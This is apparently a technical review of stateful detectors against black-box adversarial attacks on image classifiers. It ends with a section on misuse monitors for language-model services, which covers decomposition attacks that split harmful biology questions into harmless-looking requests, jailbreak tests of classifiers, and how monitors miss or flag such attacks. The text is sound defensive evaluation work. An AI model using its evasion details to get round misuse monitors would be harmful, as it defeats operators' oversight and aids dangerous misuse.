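The central comparison uses a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier and the fixed-radius detector. The researchers attacked 100 images, and the 95% Wilson intervals account for chance variation in the choice of images.

| Attack | Settings | Success rate (95% interval) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Published | 7% (3% to 14%) | 91.7% | 85% |
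| HopSkipJump | Self-adjusting | 85% (77% to 91%) | 91.7% | 14% |
| BAGS | Published | 0% (0% to 4%) | 91.7% | 92% |
| BAGS | Self-adjusting | 93% (86% to 97%) | 91.7% | 6% |

A tester who ran HopSkipJump with its published settings would report that the service keeps 85% robust accuracy and loses almost no clean accuracy. With the same detector, images and number of queries, the self-adjusting version of the attack reduces robust accuracy to 14%. Given sampling error, the first figure could be anywhere from 79% to 89% and the second from 9% to 21%, which is far too little variation to explain the difference.

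The attack success rates measured with learning attackers probably underestimate what the best attacker could do, because the researchers tried at most 30 combinations of training settings and rewards for each scenario, and learning finds only an approximate best response. Timbers and colleagues tested this in poker, using simple opponents whose exact weaknesses they could calculate. Their learned player achieved 99% of the possible gain against an opponent that played at random, compared with 65% for a hand-designed method, but only 69% against one that always called, where the hand-designed method achieved 99%. A test of a detector should therefore include hand-designed attacks as well as learned ones.

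Some of the gain in the table comes from better tuning and would have occurred without a detector. An earlier version of the paper gives average final distances on CIFAR-10, which help separate this part of the gain from the rest. Smaller distances are better for the attacker.

| Attack | No detector, published settings | No detector, self-adjusting | Fixed detector, published settings | Fixed detector, self-adjusting |
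|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.42 | 0.41 | 9.21 | 2.12 |
| BAGS | 7.22 | 0.49 | 15.17 | 2.00 |

HopSkipJump was already well tuned, and learning made almost no difference to it when there was no detector. Its improvement from 9.21 to 2.12 must therefore come from learning to deal with the detector. BAGS with its published settings still averaged 7.22 without a detector, so its 0% success against the detector is weak evidence of the detector's strength.

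The published settings are also misleading about which attack is more dangerous. HopSkipJump did better than BAGS before learning, but BAGS did at least as well afterwards. The detector still hindered both attacks. Even after learning, each ended four or five times as far from the original as it did without a detector.

In another test, the researchers left the attacks' own settings unchanged and let a program control only how strongly and how often to disguise the queries. Against the fixed detector, HopSkipJump ended at an average distance of 5.04, compared with 9.29 when it used the random disguises of Chen and colleagues. Choosing when to disguise queries therefore strengthens the attack separately from tuning its own settings, an effect that a test with hand-picked settings can miss.

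### Training in turns

The researchers next alternated between training the detector against the attacks and training new attacks against the updated detector. The table shows the success rates on MNIST with a normally trained classifier. The clean accuracies are from the BAGS and HopSkipJump tests, in that order.

| Detector | Attack | BAGS success | HopSkipJump success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
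| None | Published settings | 3% | 73% | 99.37%, 99.37% |
| None | Self-adjusting | 78% | 74% | 99.37%, 99.37% |
| Fixed radius | Published settings | 22% | 2% | 99.34%, 99.20% |
| Fixed radius | Self-adjusting | 29% | 61% | 99.37%, 99.31% |
| Trained against the published attack | Published settings | 0% | 0% | 99.31%, 99.30% |
| The same trained detector | Retrained against it | 39% | 36% | 99.32%, 98.84% |
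| Retrained against that attack | Unchanged | 0% | 0% | 99.28%, 99.34% |

With its published settings, BAGS succeeded on 3% of images without a detector and 22% with one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the paper's proof that an attack which doesn't adapt does worse against a detector, because the proof concerns average distance, which rose from 5.26 to 5.63. Some images became easier to attack while others became much harder. False labels may have changed the length of the attack's steps, which was already poorly suited to this classifier.

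A detector trained against the published attacks reached a robust accuracy of 99.3%. After the attacks were trained against this detector, robust accuracy fell to 61% under BAGS and 63% under HopSkipJump. Retraining the detector brought both attacks' success rates back to 0%. No new attacker was trained against the final detector, so this 0% measures only how well the detector handles the attacks it was trained on.

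On CIFAR-10, a detector trained against self-adjusting HopSkipJump kept that attack's success rate at 0%. The OARS version of HopSkipJump, which the detector had not encountered, succeeded on 50% of images. Robust accuracy was therefore about 46%, not the 92% implied by the first attack. After the detector trained against OARS as well, OARS succeeded on 5% of images, with an interval of 2% to 11%.

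OARS was at a disadvantage in these tests because it relies on rejections, and the service returned misleading labels instead. The result after retraining is evidence that hiding alarms helps against OARS as published, but it doesn't show how the detector would fare against a version redesigned to recognise misleading labels. The researchers say their detector fully withstands OARS. That fits the MNIST result, where OARS never succeeded, better than the CIFAR-10 result.

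A much older experiment shows why the final test needs a new opponent. Littman trained players for a simple football game on a grid of 20 squares. One player, which learned by playing another learner, won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76% against a hand-written one, but none against a new challenger trained to beat it. Players trained for the worst case won only about half of their games against the hand-written opponent, but more than a third against challengers trained to beat them.

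More rounds of training don't remove the need to test with an adaptive attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, alternated nine rounds of attack and defence for a program that plays the board game Go. The final defender beat the attackers from all previous rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against it when the defender examined 512 possibilities per move. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. A detector has a harder task because it must also avoid flagging legitimate customers, whereas a Go program can play well against strange opponents without playing worse against normal ones.

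Alternating rounds can fail in other ways. *DACE* (2026), which uses them to train language models against attackers, describes attackers that settle on a few effective strategies and defenders that become vulnerable again to attacks they once resisted. A final test therefore needs to include old attacks as well as new ones.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together and found attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those found by an attacker trained against a fixed defender. But its safety guarantee applies only at equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its policy alone, and training may never reach it. Littman warns that two simultaneous learners can both stop improving too early.

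When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained an attacker and a detector against each other, the outcome depended on the training settings. HopSkipJump succeeded on 36% of MNIST images in the best run for the attacker and on none in the best run for the detector. Either run alone would give a misleading picture of the detector, which may be why the researchers relied mainly on training one side at a time.

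All of these tests involve one attack at a time. The detector compares each query only with the last one it flagged, so two simultaneous attacks might keep replacing each other's reference query. The researchers say their method of storing queries could be extended to handle this, but they did not test this extension.

### Blacklight and adversarial training

The same researchers also tested Blacklight. On MNIST, HopSkipJump succeeded on 2% of images with its published settings, 46% with OARS and 52% with reinforcement learning. Robust accuracy fell from 97% to 48%, while clean accuracy stayed at 99.37%. With 100 images per test, the difference between 46% and 52% could easily be chance. The difference is clearer for BAGS, which never succeeded with OARS but succeeded on 17% of images with reinforcement learning.

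The paper reports that its detector outperforms Blacklight. On MNIST, whether it does depends on the comparison. Attackers who trained against the paper's detector succeeded on up to 39% of images, and those who trained against Blacklight succeeded on up to 52%. This difference is slightly too small to rule out chance. Against BAGS alone, Blacklight did better, and it had no measurable effect on clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results for Blacklight with an adversarially trained model can't show which detector is better, because the paper prints identical figures for both attacks, probably by mistake.

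Adversarial training gives some further protection, but the loss of clean accuracy varies greatly. On MNIST, it lowered the undefended model's clean accuracy from 99.37% to 99.15%. It also reduced the success rate of attacks trained to beat the learning detector, from 39% to 27% for BAGS and from 36% to 16% for HopSkipJump. The lower of the two robust accuracies rose from 61% to 72%, a gain of about 12 points, while clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 points.

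On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points. In the earlier version of the paper, it raised the average final distance of the retrained BAGS attack from 1.18 to 2.16, which is still within the limit of 3. The same defence can therefore be worth the loss of clean accuracy on digits but not on photographs.

### Clean accuracy when nobody is attacking

In most of these experiments, half of all queries came from an attacker, but a real service would probably see a far smaller share. The researchers therefore ran their trained detectors on CIFAR-10 again with only benign queries, and all four detectors became less accurate. Without a detector, the model's clean accuracy is 91.69%.

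| Attack the detector trained against | Half of queries from an attacker | No attacker | Loss with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGS, published settings | 91.55% | 90.91% | 0.78 points |
| BAGS, self-adjusting | 91.38% | 90.95% | 0.74 points |
| HopSkipJump, published settings | 91.59% | 90.48% | 1.21 points |
| HopSkipJump, self-adjusting | 91.62% | 90.86% | 0.83 points |

With an attacker present, the loss was only 0.07 to 0.31 points. The loss from the detector was therefore two to twelve times as large without an attacker. Since the loss can't exceed the false-positive rate, the detectors must have flagged at least 0.7% to 1.2% of benign queries.

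Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the changed mix of traffic and suggest retraining the detector for the mix that a service receives. But an attacker decides when to attack, so the mix can change faster than a service can retrain. The detector's design may also contribute. During an attack, its reference query usually comes from the attacker and looks unlike most customers' images. When there is no attack, any newly flagged query is a customer's image, and other customers' images may resemble it more.

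An active attacker can also affect clean accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy with the detector trained against published HopSkipJump fell from 99.30% to 98.84% after the attack was retrained against that detector, so the loss relative to the undefended model grew from 0.07 to 0.53 percentage points. The detector's radius depends on recently flagged queries, so an attacker's behaviour can change how the service treats other customers. With a fixed threshold, customers' false alarms depend mainly on their own images.

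Blacklight's clean accuracy equalled the undefended model's in every test. This is slightly better than expected, given that Feng and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged 0.2% of a million images. The benign queries were probably too easy, because they were unrelated test images and the added noise would have made even repeated images differ.

The learning detector probably has the same problem with similar benign images that Lee and colleagues describe in the Chen detector and Blacklight, and the problem may be worse on video. The detector's encoder is designed to ignore small changes, so it would place consecutive frames close together. If the detector wrongly flagged one frame, that frame would become the reference for the next, which would then probably be flagged too. A single false alarm could lead to a long run of wrong labels for one customer. The benign images in these tests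 were unrelated, so such a run had little chance to start.

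## Detectors built to withstand adaptive attacks

The OARS attacks evade Blacklight and PIHA by spacing their queries a little further apart. Designers of later detectors looked for signs of an attack that remain even with wider spacing, and they reported strong protection with few false alarms. In 2026, other researchers re-tested three of these detectors and found attacks that succeeded against all three.

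### Graphs of related queries

QPA, the detector presented in *Query Provenance Analysis*, uses PIHA's fingerprint of each image. It links each new query to the stored query that shares the most hashes with it, so related queries gradually form a graph. If even the best match falls below a similarity cut-off, the new query stays unlinked. The designers set this cut-off from the similarities among 1,000 benign images loaded at the start.

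Each link has a weight, the share of hashes that its two queries have in common. The anomaly score of a graph G is the sum of these weights:

score(G) = Σ similarity(query, its closest earlier query), summed over the links in G.

The score is a sum rather than an average, so it rises with every linked query. An attacker who halves the similarity between neighbouring queries but needs twice as many queries gets the same score.

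A statistical test for outliers then picks out graphs whose scores are far above the rest. A small neural network, trained on graphs from known attacks and benign traffic, classifies each of these graphs as malicious or benign based on its shape. It is applied only to graphs of at least 15 queries. The service rejects queries that belong to a graph classified as malicious.

In one test, NES with OARS kept every query below the pairwise threshold, but the group's score kept rising, and the attack failed after 614 queries. The same attack got past Blacklight after 3,075 queries.

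When attack queries made up 1% of the traffic, QPA flagged 96% of them on average and 0.04% of benign images from four standard collections. On CIFAR-10, its false-positive rate was between 0.03% and 0.18%, no better than Blacklight's. Its advantage is much clearer on video frames, of which it flagged only 0.23%. The neural network greatly reduces false positives, which averaged 5.29% without it in a test with HopSkipJump.

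OARS attacks succeeded against QPA 4.08% of the time on average. They never succeeded on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the Square version succeeded 20% of the time and the QEBA version 18%. QPA's designers explain that these attacks sometimes need fewer than ten queries, which makes the graph too small for QPA to assess.

### The angle between successive changes

GWAD, which Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, designed, ignores the distance between queries. It subtracts each query from the next to get a change, δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, and computes the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

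cos θ = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ × ‖δᵢ‖).

The result is 1 if two changes point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

HopSkipJump estimates a gradient by adding random noise to one image x, so three successive queries are x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃. The changes between them are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. With thousands of pixel values, independent noise vectors are almost exactly perpendicular and have almost the same length, ℓ. The dot product of the two changes is therefore about −ℓ², and each change has length of about √2 × ℓ, so the cosine of the angle between them is about −½. NES samples in opposite pairs, x + u₁ and x − u₁, and the same calculation gives a cosine of about −1/√2, or −0.71.

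The length ℓ cancels in both cases, so an attacker who samples more widely to evade Blacklight does not change these angles. This is probably why OARS does so badly against GWAD.

Unrelated photographs also have an average cosine of about −½, since successive photographs behave a little like independent random vectors. For CIFAR-10, the supplement to *Mind the Gap* gives a mean of −0.494 and a variance that implies a standard deviation of 0.39. These cosines are more spread out than an attack's, which cluster around one or two values. GWAD sorts the last 256 cosines into a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained to recognise six attacks and benign traffic. The benign training examples were random numbers drawn from bell curves, not real queries.

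Park and colleagues report that GWAD detected more than 99.4% of the queries in those six attacks. Its false-positive rate was 0% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 0.03% on ImageNet, 0% on street scenes filmed from a car and 1.29% on infrared aerial pictures taken at night. The rate was still 17.99% on heads cropped from consecutive film frames, though lower than Blacklight's 25.47%. At GWAD's rate, rejecting flagged queries would lower a classifier's accuracy from 91.73% to 75.2%.

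GWAD also depends on attack queries arriving one after another. When Park and colleagues mixed unrelated images into an attack, detection stayed perfect up to 1.5 unrelated images per attack query but fell to practically zero at ten. A busy service would produce this mixture if GWAD monitored all customers' queries as a single stream. An improved version, GWAD+, first sets aside any image whose outlines do not resemble those of a recent query. It detected more than 99% of attack queries in the same mixture.

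### An encoder trained to match altered copies

AdvQDet, by Wang and colleagues, still compares queries in pairs but uses a better feature extractor. It is based on CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. Wang and colleagues add 20 adjustable inputs to CLIP's image encoder and train these on ImageNet. For two altered copies a and b of the same image, the training minimises

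−log [exp(sim(a, b)/T) / Σ exp(sim(a, k)/T)],

where sim is the cosine between two descriptions, T is a constant, and the sum runs over the other images in the training batch. This pulls a and b together and pushes other images away. Half of the training signal comes from ordinary alterations, and half from copies with adversarial perturbations.

The encoder turns each new query into a vector of 512 numbers, and AdvQDet compares it with the stored vectors of all users' earlier queries. It flags the new query if any cosine similarity is above 0.95 for small images or 0.90 for larger ones. The service then returns the answer it stored for the matching earlier query.

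Seven attacks on five image collections never succeeded against AdvQDet, which detected them after an average of 2.66 queries. Six OARS attacks never succeeded either. Wang and colleagues also simulated an attacker with full access to the encoder, but they counted the defence as successful once any query matched, which happened within the first five queries. The service does not ban anyone after a match, so such an attacker could carry on, and the test does not show that the attack would fail.

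Wang and colleagues did not measure AdvQDet's false-positive rate. They argue in an appendix that a stronger encoder should distinguish attack queries from natural images, but they assume that natural images are spread out, which video frames are not. Without a measured rate, nobody could tell how much AdvQDet's protection reduced clean accuracy.

### Similarity, then scores over time

The two-phase detector of Lee and colleagues starts with a loose similarity check. Like Blacklight, it rounds pixel values and compares short windows of them, but it rounds to coarser steps and adds secret randomness to the rounding. Less similar queries can still match, so this phase flags more attack queries and also more customer queries. It collects matching queries into groups and passes a group to the second phase when it has at least 15 queries.

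The second phase is meant to remove the false alarms. It takes the model's score for the label it gave to the first image in the group, and follows that score through the later images. During an attack the score tends to drift, because each query depends on earlier answers. For stills from a camera, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary at random. They check this with the Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations rₖ between scores that are k queries apart:

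Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over the chosen values of k,

where n is the number of scores. The detector flags the group if unrelated scores would produce so large a Q less than 2.5% of the time. By construction, then, the test should flag about 2.5% of benign groups whose scores really are unrelated, and Lee and colleagues measured 2%.

Successive scores from a real camera may be related. If somebody walks slowly towards the lens, the model's score for "empty car park" will drift. The researchers shuffled the stills in the main experiment, which removed any such trend. They also ran a separate test on 100 sequences of successive stills and flagged none, but with so few sequences the true flagging rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

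In the main experiment, the false-positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and averaged 6% on ImageNet, ranging from 3% to 9% depending on the attack. The paper defines this rate in two ways, once as the share of benign queries that are flagged and once as the share of flagged queries that are benign. Only the first definition fits the results, because under the second the false-positive and true-positive rates would have to add up to 100%, and the paper reports a 6% false-positive rate alongside a 100% true-positive rate.

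The new detector's false-alarm rate of 6% per query is 30 times the 0.2% that Feng and colleagues measured for Blacklight. Rejecting those queries would lower a classifier's accuracy from 91.73% to 86.2%. But the benign traffic was much harder than in Feng and colleagues' test, since 2,000 of the 7,000 images were camera stills. Blacklight with its default settings flagged 42% of the same traffic, seven times as much as the new detector.

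The rate for a service that receives only ordinary photographs is harder to estimate. Six per cent of 7,000 is 420 false alarms. The rate for ordinary photographs could be anywhere from zero, if stills caused all of these, to 8.4%, if stills caused none. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to images with overlapping backgrounds, which suggests that at least some ordinary photographs caused false alarms.

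The evidence that the detector withstands adaptive attackers is limited. Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack against it on 20 images from each dataset, and neither attack ever succeeded. On CIFAR-10, however, the same attacks also failed completely against default Blacklight, which Feng and colleagues had beaten with them on 82% and 98% of images. The CIFAR-10 test was evidently too weak to distinguish a good detector from a poor one. On ImageNet, the attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images, so their failure against the detector there is stronger evidence.

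The researchers also tested OARS against only the first phase, and they report no attack adapted to the score test. Because the second phase can only cancel alarms, the complete detector flags fewer queries than the first phase alone, so an attack that fails against the first phase might succeed against the complete detector.

| Detector | Sign of an attack | False-positive rate | Success rate of OARS attacks |
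|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Growing graph of linked queries | 0.04% on standard images, 0.23% on video frames | 0% to 20% |
| GWAD | Repeated angles between changes | 0% to 0.03% on standard images, 17.99% on film frames | 0% to 5% |
| AdvQDet | Close match under a tuned encoder | Not reported by its designers | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | Similar queries with drifting scores | 0% (CIFAR-10) and 6% (ImageNet), with camera stills included | 0%, first phase only |

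### AdvQDet's missing false-positive rate

In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-tested QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They write that 0% success for OARS was claimed for all three detectors, but strictly this is true only of AdvQDet.

They measured AdvQDet's false alarms on German traffic signs, a dataset that Wang and colleagues had used. At the recommended threshold of 0.95, AdvQDet flagged 0.5% of stop signs, 31.84% of 30 km/h signs and 72.63% of 80 km/h signs. At 0.90, these rates rose to 16.41%, 90.69% and 99.5%. Speed-limit signs differ only in their numerals, and the encoder is trained to ignore small differences.

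Ali and colleagues counted an alarm only if the matching image belonged to a different class. This makes the figures worse than they look, because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored answer for the matching image, and the right answer for a different sign is wrong for the query. With Wang and colleagues' classifier, which is 94.96% accurate on traffic signs, clean accuracy on 80 km/h signs could fall to about 26% in the worst case. When queries show a mix of signs, the store may also contain another 80 km/h sign that matches more closely and supplies the right answer.

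The supplement to *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* reports further tests at a threshold of 0.90, in which 97.47% of pictures of a common skin cancer matched a picture of something non-cancerous. A patient could therefore receive someone else's reassuring answer. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining the adjustable inputs on such pictures might help.

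Across seven ImageNet classes of 50 images each, the rate ranged from 6% for lemons to 58% for great white sharks. The researchers say that not all other classes behaved this way, and they give no overall rate. AdvQDet's clean accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore unknown, but the results show that its false alarms are not always harmless.

### Attacks that succeeded

GWAD failed even against a Square attack that had not been adapted to evade it. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged 8.7% of the queries. With a limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of the images, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries.

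Park and colleagues had instead limited the total size of the change relative to the image, but nearly all the successes at 0.01 also met their limit. With their 93.07% accurate classifier, robust accuracy would be 33.7% at a limit of 0.01 and 0.2% at 0.05, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be unaffected. GWAD was trained on six attacks that did not include Square, and the calculation that gives −½ does not apply to Square because it changes patches instead of adding noise.

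A shorter history helped GWAD detect the attack but hardly helped stop it. When Ali and colleagues reduced the histogram from 256 values to 16, GWAD flagged 42% of the queries at the 0.01 limit, but the attack still succeeded on 59% of images.

Ordinary Square also succeeded against QPA, on 32.5% of 200 ImageNet images in a single run with a perturbation limit of 0.05. QPA flagged 98.1% of the queries, so the attacker received about 13 answers to 700 queries. A version of Square that changes 150 patches at once succeeded on 59.5% of the images. In QPA's original evaluation, every OARS attack on ImageNet had a success rate of 0%, which implies a robust accuracy of 78.3% with the classifier used there. The stronger Square attack would reduce robust accuracy to 31.7%, while clean accuracy would be practically the same.

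Ali and colleagues attribute QPA's weakness to how the change to an image is measured. When they limited the straight-line distance to 0.5 or 1.0, instead of limiting the change to each value, Square succeeded on only 1% of images. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.05 moves it a distance of 19.4. The straight-line limits were therefore far stricter, and the difference in success may be due more to the size of the allowed change than to how it is measured.

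AdvQDet withstood ordinary Square much better, so Ali and colleagues designed a new attack, DazzlePatch. It searches for an adversarial example while disguising its queries so that the encoder treats most of them as unrelated. They ran it repeatedly from new random starting points and raised the limit when progress stalled. The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet images on which at least one run had succeeded. They ran the attack against QPA 5 times at a limit of 0.05, for a total of 10 runs by the end of 0.07 and 15 by the end of 0.09. The corresponding totals for AdvQDet were 10, 16 and 22. "Square" here means the version with many patches, and the last column is for a service that also crops images at random.

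| Stage | QPA, Square | QPA, DazzlePatch | AdvQDet, Square | AdvQDet, DazzlePatch | AdvQDet with cropping, DazzlePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, limit 0.05 | 59.5% | 34.5% | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| All runs at 0.05 | 67.5% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| After the runs at 0.07 | 88.0% | 77.0% | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| After the runs at 0.09 | 96.0% | 87.5% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

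The 39% figure is comparable with AdvQDet's original test because Wang and colleagues also used a limit of 0.05. The classifier had labelled all the images correctly before they were attacked, so for a classifier with 76% accuracy, such as the ImageNet model in Lee and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy would be 46% at a limit of 0.05 and 19% at 0.09.

Weaknesses in the detector explain only part of this. AdvQDet flagged 99.71% of the Square queries, so a run of 700 queries yielded about two real answers. An attack that succeeds with two answers has hardly searched, and mostly succeeded through a lucky random change. Ali and colleagues make this point about ordinary Square, whose 4.5% success came entirely from first queries, which no stateful detector can catch. They call it a limitation of the classifier. At a limit of 0.09, such luck may account for much of Square's 49%, and the natural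 defence would be a more robust classifier.

### How restarts add up

Each run in these tests represents an attacker who starts again after the service has emptied its store. If every run succeeds on a given image with the same independent chance p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack needs a success rate p of only about 6.2% per run to reach 75.5% over 22 runs. A detector could hold an attack to 6% in a single test, which most papers would report as a strong result, and still fail on three-quarters of the images against an attacker who tried 22 times.

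The actual runs were neither equal nor independent. According to the supplement, the first run against AdvQDet succeeded on 42 images, the next three on 9, 9 and 7 more, and the remaining six at the 0.05 limit on another 11 between them. If each run had independently had a 21% chance of success on every image, ten runs would have succeeded on 90.5% of the images instead of 39%. Some images are easy to attack, while others withstand every attempt. When the chance pᵢ differs between images, the share that survives after k runs is the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which is always at least as large as the share calculated from the average chance.

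Much of the later progress came from loosening the limits. The first run at 0.07 added 14 images and the first at 0.09 added 20, while the runs before them had added one or two. At the original limit, restarts alone raised DazzlePatch's success from 21% to 39%, which is the fairer measure of how much persistence helps.

Restarts also undermine the QPA paper's estimate of how long an attack would take. The detector empties its store every 24 hours, and the paper calculates that an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes the next day would need 333 days. That is the average length of an attack, 6,721 queries, divided by the average number of queries QPA needs to detect one, 20.2. The same calculation gives 19 days for Square on ImageNet and less than four for SurFree on CIFAR-10. The many-patch version of Square does not need to resume an old search, and it succeeded on 67.5% of the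 images with five fresh starts, which would take five days.

A service could slow such an attacker down by emptying its store less often, but a larger store causes more false alarms. Memory also limits how large the store can grow. Wang and colleagues estimate that AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 million queries.

### Random cropping as a remedy

Ali and colleagues propose combining AdvQDet with input randomisation. They crop each image to a random portion and enlarge it to the usual size before processing it. This removes part of DazzlePatch's disguise, so AdvQDet flags more queries (56% instead of 41% in the first run). The randomness also makes the model's answers less consistent, which hinders any search that relies on small differences between them.

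Cropping reduced the attack's success after all 22 runs from 75.5% to 49%, and at the original limit from 39% to 21.5%. This attack was designed for AdvQDet without cropping. When the researchers changed its settings to suit cropping and allowed 5,000 queries instead of 700, success in a single run at 0.05 rose from 11% to 17%. That is close to the original attack's 21% without cropping, so much of the benefit in a single run may be that the attacker has to send more queries.

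The paper does not report clean accuracy with cropping, although cropping could affect every customer on every query. A crop may cut off the object that the customer wants identified. Cropping may also cause more false alarms, because benign photographs that differ mainly at the edges become more alike when cropped.

One can still calculate how cropping would affect robust accuracy for different losses of clean accuracy. For the classifier with 76% accuracy and the ten runs at 0.05, robust accuracy would rise from 46% to 60% if cropping left clean accuracy unchanged. Each point of clean accuracy lost would reduce that 60% by about 0.8 points, so cropping would improve robust accuracy unless clean accuracy fell below 59%. Whether a gain of up to 13 points justifies the loss to customers depends on how much clean accuracy cropping loses, which the experiment did not measure.

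### When an adaptive attack becomes a fixed one

OARS was an adaptive attack against Blacklight because it adjusted the spacing of queries, the one thing Blacklight measured. The same adjustment doesn't affect the angles that GWAD measures. When Ali and colleagues ran the OARS version of Square against AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet images, the detector let through only the first three of the attack's 700 queries, and the attack used all three to tune itself. It succeeded on none of the images, even after four restarts. OARS still responded to feedback in these tests, but only in ways its designers had fixed in advance for other detectors.

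Adapting an attack to one detector can make it less effective against another. Park and colleagues found that the OARS version of Square succeeded against GWAD on 5% of images, whereas in a later test ordinary Square succeeded on up to 99.8%. The two tests used different limits, which may explain some of the gap. But OARS makes Square change several patches at once to evade similarity checks, and Ali and colleagues observed that GWAD detects this many-patch version more easily than the ordinary one.

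A detector that withstands OARS may only have switched to a signal that OARS does not affect, although failing against OARS does show a problem. DazzlePatch, which Ali and colleagues offer as a new benchmark for stateful detectors, will have the same limitation. It already did worse against QPA than the many-patch Square attack at every stage of the test.

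## Account monitoring in language-model services

The detectors for images rely on an attack's queries being related, usually because they are variations on one picture. Requests that misuse a language model can have little in common on the surface. In a decomposition attack, a person splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. A service has to remember earlier requests to detect this, and it will then also flag some honest customers.

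Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how well such attacks work. They generated 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and that a weak model without safeguards cannot answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of them when asked directly. When the weak model split up each question, put the parts to GPT-5 and assembled the replies, it got 50.6% right. The researchers call an attacker's gain from the strong model misuse uplift:

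uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone.

The subtraction matters because these are multiple-choice questions, and the weak model gets some right by guessing.

### What changes from images to text

An attacker can word a request to a language model in any way that gets a useful answer, whereas an image attack must stay within a distance ε of a given picture.

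The success rate of attacks on a language model also depends on how detailed an answer must be to count as a success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's safeguards by asking people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, then compared the results with those of an unrestricted model. Nine of the 113 submitted attacks drew answers to more than six questions with at least half as much detail as the unrestricted model gave. No attack drew equally detailed answers to more than five.

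Similarity to a user's own past requests is weak evidence of an attack, because honest users routinely rephrase and ask follow-up questions. If an attacker splits a task into parts, the resulting requests may resemble one another less than the messages in an ordinary debugging session. Returning a stored answer is the least disruptive response to a false alarm in image services, but it works poorly here because a follow-up question may look much like the previous one and still need a different answer.

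The counterpart of clean accuracy is usefulness on benign requests. If a service wrongly refuses a share f of these requests and its other answers average quality u, its usefulness is (1 − f)u, provided the refusals are spread evenly across requests. Most studies report only f, the rate of wrongful refusals or flags.

### Remembering a conversation

The simplest monitors remember only the current conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested such monitors on 583 benign conversations and 582 in which a user splits up a harmful task. Each monitor is a language model that scores how suspicious the conversation is as it unfolds. The table shows results for one model, Gemma 4, when the monitor may flag at most 10% of benign conversations. The last column counts only harmful conversations first flagged between the assistant's first harmful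 step and the completion of the task.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of all requests so far | 96% | 17% |
| The assistant's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model call picks out | 93% | 50% |

Memory helps detection, but most of the badly timed flags came too early. Although an early flag prevents the harm, it is often based on preparatory steps that honest users may also take.

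The researchers also made versions in which the assistant refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, since the assistant did nothing harmful. A service that monitors accounts might not count them as false alarms, because the user did make the request.

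One model wrote all of the assistant's replies in these conversations, and the attacks were fixed in advance. The results show what memory adds under controlled conditions, but we can't estimate from them how often a monitor would interrupt real customers.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small network to read a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The network carries a running summary through the conversation. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of benign conversations. At that threshold, it flagged 5.44% of benign conversations in a similar test set but 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, so the false-positive rate differed about tenfold depending on what honest users were doing.

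They also replayed attacks that had succeeded without the monitor. The share of attempts that succeeded and went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But 16 of the 88 harmful goals still had at least one successful attempt that escaped the monitor, down from 77. The count of goals is more informative about an attacker who can keep trying. The program that produced the attacks had no feedback from the monitor, so this was a fixed attack.

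### Remembering an account

A monitor that stores only the current conversation can't use earlier prompts as evidence once the user opens a new chat. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead keep up to 30 prompts for each account, choosing the ones that a first classifier rates as most harmful. A language model checks these prompts along with each new query, and if it classifies the user as harmful, the service denies all of that user's later requests. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, which an attacker can push out with harmless questions.

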